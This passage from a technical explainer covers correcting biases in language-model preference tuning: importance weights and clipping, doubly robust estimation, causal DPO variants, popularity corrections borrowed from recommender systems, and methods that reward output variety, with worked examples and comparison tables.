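Dividing by μ is the same correction as for the films. Multiplying by π accounts for how often the new model gives each response. These weights change only the estimate, whereas dividing rewards by an outcome's frequency in reinforcement learning changes the goal.

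The difficulty is that the weights can be very large. A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if the new model makes each of 200 tokens 1.05 times as likely, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The long sleep plan whose log-probability rose by 20 nats during training would have a weight of about 485 million.

*VESPO* (2026), a method for training on responses from older versions of a model, notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with length. If the ratio for each token is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, independently of the others, the weights still average 1, but for 200 tokens their variance is about 2,500. By a standard rule of thumb, about 2,500 old responses would then give developers about as much information as one response from the new model.

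### Keeping the weights under control

Clipping limits how large a weight can be. If the site in the first example capped weights at 5, film B would get 80 × 5 = 400 likes, and film A would again come first with 500. Clipping reduces noise but underweights items that were rarely shown but well liked, which are the items the correction was meant to help. In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, it still improved the results when clicks were scarce.

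Reinforcement learning on language models routinely uses clipping. Developers often update a model several times on the same batch of responses, so the model comes to differ from the version that wrote them. GRPO and the older algorithm PPO compare each token's new probability with its old one and typically stop reinforcing the token once the ratio passes 1.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6 before it reaches the limit, but one that started at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *EPIC* (2026) describes how a later method, DAPO, made the limits asymmetric to encourage exploration. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) points out that this clipping also discards information about the tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

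Clipping can fall mostly on tokens that carry little meaning. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) examined failed training runs and found that most of the clipped tokens were angle brackets and other formatting symbols. These symbols recur constantly, which the paper suggests makes the weights more erratic.

Self-normalisation divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. Suppose film B reaches 120 people instead of the expected 100, and 96 of them like it. Ordinary weighting gives 960 likes out of 1,000. Dividing by the total weight of 1,200 instead gives the correct figure of 80 per cent. This introduces a bias in limited samples, which was negligible in the tests by Schnabel and colleagues but can be large with language models. If three responses have weights of 17,000, 1 and 1, the self-normalised estimate is essentially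 the first response's score.

Self-normalisation also cannot make up for missing responses. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with clipping to divide weight among the correct answers in a group. This correction is unavailable if the group contains no correct answer, so it does not help a solution that the older model never sampled.

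Using units smaller than the whole response also avoids enormous products. The table shows how several methods treat a response whose tokens have all become 1.05 times as likely.

| Method | Weight after 20 tokens | Weight after 200 tokens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 2.7 | 17,000 | A few responses dominate |
| Whole response, limited to 5 | 2.7 | 5 | Undervalues responses the old model rarely gave |
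| Each token separately | 1.05 on each | 1.05 on each | Ignores the changed probability of the preceding text |
| Average ratio per token | 1.05 | 1.05 | Ignores length |
| Text up to and including each token | Rises from 1.05 to 2.7 | Rises from 1.05 to 17,000 | Late tokens have very large weights |

GRPO weights each token separately. GSPO, a related algorithm, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it treats the short and long responses alike although their true weights differ by a factor of more than 6,000. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that weighting each token by the ratio for the text up to that point makes that token's part of the update correct on average. This is less noisy than using the whole response's ratio because it leaves out later tokens. The weights still grow over a long response, so the method also limits them.

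According to *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), dropping PPO's clipping removes only the bias that clipping causes; weighting tokens separately is still an approximation, and large weights can still amplify noise.

### Adding a prediction

Doubly robust estimation reduces the reliance on weights by starting from a prediction. A model first predicts how people will rate each response, and the weights then correct only the errors in that prediction:

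$$\hat V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(y)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}\,\big(z_i - \hat g(y_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the predicted rating and $z_i$ is the actual rating of logged response $y_i$.

In the film example, suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of users, or 600 people, will like B. The prediction implies 60 likes among the 100 users who saw B, but the site recorded 80. Dividing the 20 extra likes by the propensity of 0.1 gives 200, and adding that to the predicted 600 gives an estimate of 800.

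If the prediction had been the correct 80 per cent, there would have been no error to correct, and the estimate would have been 800 even with the wrong propensity. The method therefore works if either the prediction or the propensity is correct. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 60 per cent and a propensity of 0.2, the estimate is 700, which is closer to the true 800 than the 600 from the prediction alone or the 400 from the weights alone.

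*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies both kinds of estimate to data in which each person rates a single text numerically. Such data can mislead because, for example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly. Lin and colleagues therefore use crowdsourced ratings, where the researchers assign texts to readers at random and so know the propensities. The doubly robust estimate can also use predictions learned from larger datasets without random assignment.

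Reweighting requires that every text the model could produce had some chance of being shown. This condition fails when readers get texts at random from a fixed collection, because a language model also gives some probability to texts outside it. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because developers usually fine-tune the model on similar text first. Even so, reweighting alone provides no evidence about kinds of response that the collection doesn't contain.

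Xu and colleagues extended the doubly robust method to pairs of responses. They estimated how often a new model's responses would beat the reference model's, using a preference model for the predictions and the two models' likelihoods for the weights. They proved that the remaining bias depends on the error in the preference model multiplied by the error in the reference probabilities. If both errors are around 10 per cent, the bias is on the order of 1 per cent.

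They checked this on a language model they had tuned to write positive film reviews. Its true win rate against the reference model, as judged by an automatic sentiment classifier, was 68.1 per cent. They then replaced the preference model's predictions with random numbers, the reference model with an untuned one, or both. With a moderately large sample, the estimate was accurate when either the preference model or the reference model was right. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely shrank beyond 800 comparisons.

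Their training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximizes the model's estimated win rate, subject to a KL penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred DRPO's output to that of seven variants of DPO in 57.5 to 98.5 per cent of comparisons. The top figure is so high that the opposing method may have been poorly tuned for the task. On general assistant requests, the version using a Bradley-Terry model beat standard reinforcement learning 57 per cent of the time and was about level with DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did better.

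The proofs assume that the ratios between the models have an upper limit, and the working version clips the ratios, so it doesn't have the full guarantee. As with the Borda count, a response's score still depends on how it fares against what the reference model usually writes.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the known reference model without importance weights. They train a flexible preference model, have the reference model write additional pairs, and predict the labels for those pairs. They then correct the usual training loss by adding the average predicted loss on the new pairs minus the predicted loss on the original ones. If the reference model is right, this correction averages zero, but it cancels some of the random variation in which pairs the graders saw.

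 On Anthropic's public comparison data, responses from the resulting models won 77 to 81 per cent of comparisons with those from standard methods.

### Causal versions of DPO

Two methods from 2026 deal with common causes without propensity weights. They use backdoor adjustment, which estimates the result separately for each value of the common cause, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often each value occurs. In the horror example, 90 per cent of fans and 20 per cent of other users like the film. Each group is half of the users, so the average is again 55 per cent.

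Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to two public datasets in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. In one, the labels come from votes on Reddit, and the common cause is which of 18 communities a discussion took place in. The community influences the questions people ask, the answers they write and the votes they cast. In the other dataset, from Anthropic, the common cause is whether the graders were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The method adds a community or task label to the prompt, calculates the DPO loss, and averages the loss over several labels.

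Each pair keeps its original winner whichever label the method adds, so an answer that won in a forum for academics also counts as the winner when the label names a forum for anthropologists. The model therefore learns to ignore the label. True backdoor adjustment would require it to learn how the other community would have voted. Ignoring the label may also be a mistake, since a request for help with hacking a phone should be judged by different standards from a request for a poem.

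The gains were small. The share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was 3 to 6 percentage points higher than with DPO on the Reddit data and 1 to 3 points higher on Anthropic's. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs, so each share would have a standard error of about 3 points. All six differences favoured the new method, but the largest of the three models wrote slightly worse responses on Anthropic's data than after DPO. Le and colleagues assume that they have measured every important common cause, and acknowledge that the correction is incomplete if they haven't.

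Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, first confirmed Gao and colleagues' finding that DPO can make a language-model recommender favour popular items. Their method, CausalDPO, groups training examples by the model's internal representations of them and penalises differences between the groups' outputs, without requiring anyone to name the causes. It aims to keep preferences that hold in all circumstances and discard those that depend on a season, a promotion or an item's popularity.

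CausalDPO improved results by an average of 17 per cent across four kinds of change between training and test data. This is good evidence that it helps when conditions change, but weaker evidence that it finds causes. A group might correspond to a lockdown or a sale, but it might also correspond to people who like horror films, in which case the penalty would suppress a real difference in taste.

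### Film titles made of tokens

Recommenders built on language models write an item's title one token at a time, which complicates propensity correction. *Dual Debiasing in LLM-based Recommendation* (Lu, Man and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse propensity scoring to such systems, but a weight based on how often the site showed a film corrects only part of the bias. A language model also learns during pretraining which items are well known (*Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, 2025). It may therefore recommend a famous film that the site has never shown, and display logs contain no propensity for that.

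Tokens also differ in how much information they provide about an item. Once a model has written "The Lord of the", the next word is nearly certain, so it provides little information about the user's taste. *IGD* (2025) describes how such predictable tokens inflate the scores of long titles, while words that many titles share, such as "The", dilute the influence of rarer ones. It weights tokens by how much they narrow the choice of title. If 250 of 1,000 equally likely titles begin with "The", that word narrows the choice by a factor of 4, while a first word unique to one title narrows it by a factor of 1,000.

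Like propensity weights, these token weights tend to favour rare things, but they reflect how informative a token is about the item rather than whether a user had a chance to see the item. Token weights could therefore make recommendations more varied without removing the advantage of a film that the site had shown nine times as often as another.

### Where language models need the correction

Thumbs-up logs are the closest match to recommender data. The model's likelihoods can be used to correct for which response each user saw, but not for which users chose to rate. Suppose 1,000 users get a flattering answer and 1,000 get a blunt one, and 600 in each group are satisfied. If 10 per cent of the satisfied users press thumbs-up after the flattering answer and 5 per cent after the blunt one, the log contains 60 ratings for the first and 30 for the second. Both answers had the same chance of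 appearing, so weighting by that chance leaves the gap at two to one. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would help, as the search engine's swaps do, if most of them replied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) is one sign that researchers are now working on reward models for this kind of data.

Public leaderboards are easier to handle. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a platform whose algorithm chooses which models to compare, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the platform's Bradley-Terry scores assume this choice is unbiased. If the Bradley-Terry model fitted every pair, an uneven choice would only make some scores noisier. But in 1.8 million votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that comparisons between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied,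 and comparisons between models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. A model's score can therefore depend on which models it is compared with.

The platform chooses which pairs to show, so it can record the probability of each one. These probabilities aren't products over hundreds of tokens, so the weights stay manageable. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's probability would give the scores the models would get if every pair were equally common. Someone still has to decide whether that is the right mixture of opponents.

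Correcting for display order is simpler still. Suppose two responses are equally good, graders choose whichever comes first 60 per cent of the time, and response A comes first in 80 of 100 comparisons. A wins 48 of those and 8 of the other 20, or 56 in total. Dividing the wins in each order by the chance of that order gives 48/0.8 + 8/0.2 = 100 weighted wins out of 200 weighted comparisons, the correct 50 per cent. Developers can avoid the problem by randomising the order so that each response is equally likely to come first.

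The correction is most needed when old comparisons are reused to tune a new model, but that is also when the weights are hardest to control. The weights of the two responses in a pair are multiplied, so if each is 17,000, the pair's weight is about 300 million. A cruder method weights kinds of response instead of exact texts. If the old model answered with a list 80 per cent of the time and a question 20 per cent, and the new model uses lists 40 per cent of the time and questions 60 per cent, the weights are only 0.5 for lists and 3 for questions. This assumes that the new model's questions are about as good as the old one's.

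Ordinary preference pairs usually don't need propensity correction. When one model writes both responses and a grader compares them side by side, every pair gets a verdict, and how often a pair appears doesn't affect the scores if they fit the graders' choices. Weighting by inverse likelihood would then mostly add noise. A response 10 nats less likely than another would count 22,000 times as much, even though there is no evidence that graders undervalued it. If graders prefer familiar wording, they will prefer it in rare and common pairs alike, so reweighting the pairs won't remove that preference.

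## Other corrections, and which of them carry over

Other corrections subtract an item's frequency from its score, estimate the graders' bias along with the rewards, or change which responses a model trains on.

### Subtracting frequency from the score

A large recommender can't compare the item a user clicked with the whole catalogue at every training step. It usually compares it with the items that other users in the same small batch of examples clicked. Popular items appear in this losing role more often, so training pushes their scores too low. The log-frequency correction, which engineers call logQ, replaces the score $f(u,i)$ of item $i$ for user $u$ during training with

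$$f(u,i) - \log Q(i)$$

where $Q(i)$ is the item's chance of appearing in the batch. An item that appears 100 times as often then counts a hundredth as much each time. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, showed how to estimate $Q$ from a continuous stream of data. They used the correction to pick from tens of millions of YouTube videos, and live tests showed better recommendations.

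The correction is now standard at several large companies, but Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues found a flaw in it (*Correcting the LogQ Correction*, 2025). The usual formula treats the clicked item as if it were included in the comparison by chance, when it is always included. Their version leaves that item out of the sampled total and gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. They report consistent improvements, including on data from a music service with over 300 billion recorded interactions.

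Although people often describe logQ as a correction for popularity bias, it puts popularity back into the scores. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, splits the ideal score into two parts:

$$\log p(i \mid u) = \mathrm{PMI}(u,i) + \log p(i)$$

The last term is the item's overall popularity. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more likely this user is to choose the item than users in general. Suppose film A gets 9 per cent of everyone's clicks and 9 per cent of horror fans' clicks, while film B gets 1 per cent of everyone's and 4 per cent of horror fans'. For a horror fan, A's PMI is 0 and B's is log 4, or about 1.4. A model trained on batches without the correction learns roughly the PMI, so it ranks B first. With the correction, it learns the fans' actual click rates and ranks A first.

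Cheng trained a recommender with log popularity supplied separately, so that the learned score needed to contain only the PMI. The operator can then choose how much popularity to add back. On shopping logs from Alibaba covering 20,000 items, this removed 98.6 per cent of the popularity component that all users' learned scores shared. Predictions of later views worsened slightly, by 0.05 nats per view. When Cheng added recent popularity back in full, the order of the top 50 items improved, but the system recommended only 73 per cent of the catalogue, compared with 98 per cent for the ordinary model. So separating popularity doesn't by itself make recommendations more varied. Cheng acknowledges that the method also can't determine how much of an item's popularity came from exposure and how much from merit.

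Language models don't need logQ in ordinary training, because their vocabularies are small enough to sum over every token. Mutual information has been more useful. In 2015 Jiwei Li and colleagues wanted to stop conversation models from answering "I don't know" to almost anything. They scored a reply $y$ to a message $x$ by

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

so that a reply which is likely after any message loses points. The replies became more varied, but the subtraction also favours ungrammatical text, which is unlikely after any message. The researchers therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. The problem mostly disappears when the model only has to choose from a list of sensible answers, and Ari Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used a related correction for multiple-choice questions.

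Causal methods for recommenders try to remove only the part of popularity that isn't merit. Yu Zheng and colleagues (2021) gave each user and item separate scores for interest and conformity. If a user clicks an obscure film instead of a blockbuster, conformity probably isn't the reason, so the click mainly trains the interest scores. Tianxin Wei and colleagues (2021) instead estimated the part of an item's score that doesn't depend on the match with the user's taste, and subtracted some of it. But a film that almost everyone enjoys also scores well with almost any user, so this can subtract quality along with fame.

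The idea behind the interest scores does apply to graders. A grader who picks the less familiar of two responses gives clearer evidence of quality than one who picks the more familiar.

### What remains without the reference model

Applying the same subtraction in full to a tuned model would remove the reference probability from the optimum, leaving each response with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Shadow and Inkwell, the equally good cat names, would then be equally likely, but so would any other string of tokens that the reward model happened to give the same score.

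The model could then produce mostly nonsense, as in Xiao and colleagues' preference-matching experiment, and nonsense is rare in the data used to train reward models. Suppose about 30 of 50,000 tokens would make sense at each point in a response. Nonsensical 20-token responses would then outnumber sensible ones by about $10^{64}$ to 1. At β = 0.1, sensible responses would have to score about 15 points higher than nonsense just to make up half of the output, or about 150 points higher if responses were 200 tokens long. A reward model can hardly learn such gaps from human comparisons, since a response 15 points ahead would lose only about once in three million comparisons.

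### Modelling the bias in the labels

If the problem lies in the labels, developers can estimate the graders' bias and keep it out of the reward. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this for any attribute that developers name in advance, such as length. Grader $k$ has a bias $θ_k$, and the attribute $δ$ is 1 if a response has it and 0 if not:

$$P_k(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta_k(\delta_A - \delta_B)\big)$$

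DPO's implicit rewards replace $r_A$ and $r_B$, so training adjusts the language model and the biases together. Suppose two responses have equal implicit rewards and the grader's bias is one point. DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.50 in the update. BA-DPO lowers the weight to 0.27 if the winner has the favoured attribute, because the bias partly explains the win, and raises it to 0.73 if the winner lacks it.

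The researchers tested this against a known bias by adding signatures to responses, using first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated graders voted with preset biases. The reference models used each kind of name about equally often, so any imbalance after tuning had to come from the labels. The table shows how often each model signed with a name of the favoured kind.

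| Model | Names associated with | Before tuning | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Women | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Black people | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Women | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black people | 52% | 99% | 56% |

After the researchers removed the signatures, a separate reward model scored BA-DPO's responses about as highly as DPO's. But the method corrects only for attributes that developers declare. When the researchers declared just one of the two attributes, the bias towards the other remained, as did part of the bias towards the declared one.

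Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgments by 227 real graders. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers from an average of 289 tokens to 385, compared with 341 and 335 for two versions of BA-DPO. The right length is unknown because some long answers are better, so the researchers checked whether the implicit reward predicted graders' choices better when the responses differed in length. After DPO, its accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on those pairs, and after BA-DPO the gap was 0 to 2 points. An older correction designed for length shortened answers more but left the model preferring the shorter response. On the larger model, a reward model scored BA-DPO's answers lower than DPO's, 6.1 against 6.5, but it tended to give longer answers higher scores, so it is unclear how much quality fell, if at all.

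If 73 per cent of graders prefer the longer answers, those answers may be one point better, or they may be no better and the graders may share a one-point bias. The votes would be the same in either case. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model, which in effect treats the shared preference as bias. Developers can choose another target, but they have to justify it with something other than the votes.

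### Could likelihood be the declared attribute?

The formula also allows attributes that vary continuously. A developer could replace δ with a response's average log-likelihood per token under the base model, $L$, and train with

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \alpha(L_A - L_B)\big)$$

This is Zhang and colleagues' model of typicality bias, with the true usefulness learned during tuning. Ferrara and colleagues tested names, length and formatting, so we don't know how well it would work for likelihood.

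The main difficulty would again be deciding how much of the preference is bias. More predictable text is often clearer, and by default the method would probably count much of the graders' preference for clarity as typicality bias. Suppose α is 0.57, as in the HelpSteer estimate, and a clear answer beats a garbled one that is 2 nats per token less predictable. The bias term then accounts for 1.14 points of the win. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.24, so the model would learn about half as much from the pair even though the graders were right.

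A safer version would estimate α before tuning, on pairs that other readers had rated as equally clear and equally useful, and then keep it fixed. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest setting the level of a bias from a small set of judgments by graders known to be unbiased. The safer version would also limit the correction to ordinary likelihoods, because graders mark down the most predictable text.

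Even a perfect estimate would remove only the graders' contribution to Shadow's lead over Inkwell, not the reference model's.

### Choosing pairs that favour rare answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, deal with the reference model's contribution by changing which pairs DPO trains on. Their method, DivPO, samples many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. The chosen response is the rarest of those near the top of the range of scores, and the rejected one is the most common of those near the bottom. DivPO can measure rarity by a response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or with an AI judge.

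For example, suppose the names Shadow, Inkwell, Cat and Xqz score 0.90, 0.88, 0.20 and 0.10. Ordinary DPO would typically train the model to prefer Shadow, the highest scorer, to Xqz, the lowest. DivPO would train it to prefer Inkwell to Cat if Inkwell is rarer than Shadow and Cat is more common than Xqz.

In one test, models generated a fictional person's first name, birthplace and job. Llama 3.1 8B used the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. After DPO on fresh samples, distinct answers made up only 9 per cent of the valid ones, averaged over the three details. DivPO raised this to 54 per cent, and nearly all its outputs were in the right format. Every valid answer earned the same reward, so DivPO trained the model to prefer rare valid answers to common ones. This is useful for inventing characters but would be harmful for a question with one right answer.

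On stories, more variety came with lower quality, as measured by a reward model. The researchers varied how much of the range of scores counted as good or bad.

| Training | Width of each pool | Distinct words in 16 stories | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | – | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO | 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO | 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO | 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

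The tuned models supplied only five keywords for each story, and the original Llama wrote the text, so this is a limited test of story writing.

An incoherent response that the reward model overrated can benefit from being rare, as it can with MARA, the reward-rescaling method. *DIVE* (2025), a method for models that train on their own solutions, therefore discards extreme outliers before selecting for variety. This reduces the risk but may also discard an excellent answer that is unlike any other.

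In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) keep the existing pairs but give more weight to those whose winner differs more from the other responses to the same prompt. They measured this difference, called deviation, from the distances between embeddings, according to The Decoder, and used stories from a Reddit writing forum. They report more varied stories with minimal loss of quality, and their best model, with eight billion parameters, matched the variety of the human-written data.

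This weighting differs from clone weights, which treat a pair the same whichever response wins. Suppose graders prefer A to B with probability $P$, and the responses have deviations $d_A$ and $d_B$. If each pair's weight is the winner's deviation, the fitted odds become

$$\frac{d_A\,P}{d_B\,(1-P)}$$

The weighting therefore adds $\log(d_A/d_B)$ to A's lead. If A is 20 per cent more unusual than B, it gains 0.18 points, which at β = 0.1 makes it about six times as likely at the optimum. If A is twice as unusual as B, it gains 0.69 points and becomes about 1,000 times as likely. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but besides helping the model learn from rare winners, the method also changes what counts as better and magnifies careless votes for strange responses.

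### Bonuses for what nobody has tried

An exploration bonus favours rare items only while there is little evidence about them. In a standard recommender version, called an upper confidence bound, the site shows the item with the highest value of

$$\text{click rate} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is how often it has shown the item and $t$ is the number of showings of all items. Suppose film A has a click rate of 10 per cent after 10,000 showings, and film B has a rate of 8 per cent after 50. B's bonus is 0.61 and A's is 0.04, so the site shows B. If B still has a rate of 8 per cent after 5,000 showings, its bonus has fallen to 0.06 and A is ahead again. The cost is the clicks lost while the site was finding out.

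In preference tuning, nearly every response is new, so counting exact responses would give almost all of them the same bonus. *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, by Tengyang Xie, Dylan Foster and colleagues (2024), instead adds a term to DPO that lowers the likelihood of responses sampled from the reference model. The tuned model then tries other responses, graders compare them, and the next round of training uses their comparisons. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this method can find a nearly optimal model efficiently even if the starting model rarely produces good responses. In a preliminary experiment, it needed fewer comparisons than versions of DPO that don't explore.

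These bonuses address missing evidence, so they carry over well if people or reliable checks are used to evaluate the new responses. If a fixed reward model is used instead, exploration may mostly produce text that the reward model scores too highly.

### Training for variety

Tuned models don't always lack variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only distinct answers that were good enough to use, and found that tuned models produced more of them than base models did. Preference tuning, especially reinforcement learning, made the good answers repeat each other more, but it produced so many more good answers that the number of distinct ones still rose.

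Several methods from 2026 reward variety directly during reinforcement learning. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, give each story a quality score $q$ and a score $d$ for how much its genre, style, tone and named characters or places differ from those of other stories in the group. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } q < \tau \\ q + d & \text{if } q \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

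so a story earns nothing for being unusual until its quality reaches the threshold τ. Together with extra training on books, this raised measures of variety by more than 9 per cent on average compared with other methods, while overall quality held up.

*Creative Priming* also tests a reward that multiplies quality by variety. Under that rule, a response scoring 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for variety gets a reward of 0.40, while one scoring 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.36. With a quality threshold of 0.7, the lower-quality response would get no reward for its variety.

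*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets the threshold for each prompt from the original model's own scores. Its method, MoDA, also gives the model a numbered role, such as "role 3", and rewards it for answering differently in each role. In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades and the trained model named 40. Developers can leave out the role when a question has only one right answer. The method still needs separate penalties for long answers and for switching languages, which are easy ways to make answers look different.

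Other methods address supervised fine-tuning, where many models lose most of their variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among fine-tuned ones. More fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. Their remedy starts in pretraining, where the model learns to write a short note on a document's topic and contents before the text itself. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to write an answer from such a note but not which notes to write. On stories, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between the fine-tuned and base models.

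In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result about data. Before fine-tuning, in three of the four models tested, two answers from the same model to a survey question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, the rates were about equal. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied. The two studies agree if fine-tuning mostly copies the variety of its examples, whether wide or narrow.

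That suggests collecting more varied examples. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected several distinct good answers to each prompt from different models. They also added random noise to the trained model's internal representation of certain formatting tokens, so that it could learn to give different answers under different noise. The table shows results for stories by Qwen2.5-7B. Variety is the average difference in meaning between stories, and two AI models judged quality.

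| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

The version without noise was nearly as varied, so most of the added variety came from the choice of examples. The noise mattered more for quality.

Training designed to preserve variety can succeed on measures of vocabulary or meaning and still leave stories much alike. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that after such training, stories still converged on similar openings and emotional arcs.

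### When rarity is a warning

All these corrections can do harm because frequency is partly evidence of quality. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's common answers are right, but only 2 per cent of its very unusual ones are. A reward model passes 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 93 per cent of the common ones are right, but only 16 per cent of the unusual ones are. A correction that treats all passing answers alike, or prefers the rarest, discards the evidence that frequency provides. If the reward model made no errors, every passing answer would be right and the correction would not do this harm.

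The table applies this to the methods above and to those from earlier sections.

| Method | What it assumes | Does that hold in alignment? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-frequency correction | Training compares each item with a popularity-biased sample | No, language models sum over all tokens | Not needed in ordinary training |
| Mutual information | Text that is likely after any prompt is merely generic | Partly, since it is also grammatical | Use to rank sensible candidates |
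| Causal popularity adjustment | Data can separate conformity from merit | Only with outside evidence of quality | Keep the idea, not the recommender formulas |
| BA-DPO | Developers can name the bias and set its level | Often for names, less so for familiarity | Best fit for biased graders |
| DivPO | The reward model is reliable on rare responses | Yes for fixed formats, doubtful for open text | Use for creative work, with a strict threshold |
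| Deviation-weighted DPO | Unusual winners deserved to win | Only if labels are careful | Use for creative work |
| Exploration bonuses | Someone reliable judges what the model tries | Yes with fresh grading or automatic checks | Carries over well |
| Variety rewards with a quality threshold | The threshold keeps out bad answers | Depends on the reward model | Promising where users want several answers |
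| Varied fine-tuning data | The examples are both good and varied | Yes, if developers select them carefully | Carries over, but acts before preference tuning |
| Propensity weighting | Chances of exposure are known and not too small | Known, but tiny for long responses | Use for ratings logs and leaderboards |
| SPRec's self-play | Clicks show the right proportions | Not if the log reflects unequal exposure | Use for click data, not graded pairs |
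| Clone weights | Near-copies shouldn't count separately | Depends on what the scores are for | Useful when graders disagree |
| Reward rescaling (MARA) | All answers above a threshold are equally good | Yes for checkable answers | Risky with a learned reward model |
| Inverse probability scaling (IPS-GRPO) | One can count distinct outcomes | Yes for puzzles, rarely for prose | Limited use in preference tuning |
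| Verbalized sampling | The tuned model still knows the alternatives | Largely | Cheap, though a plain list often does as well |
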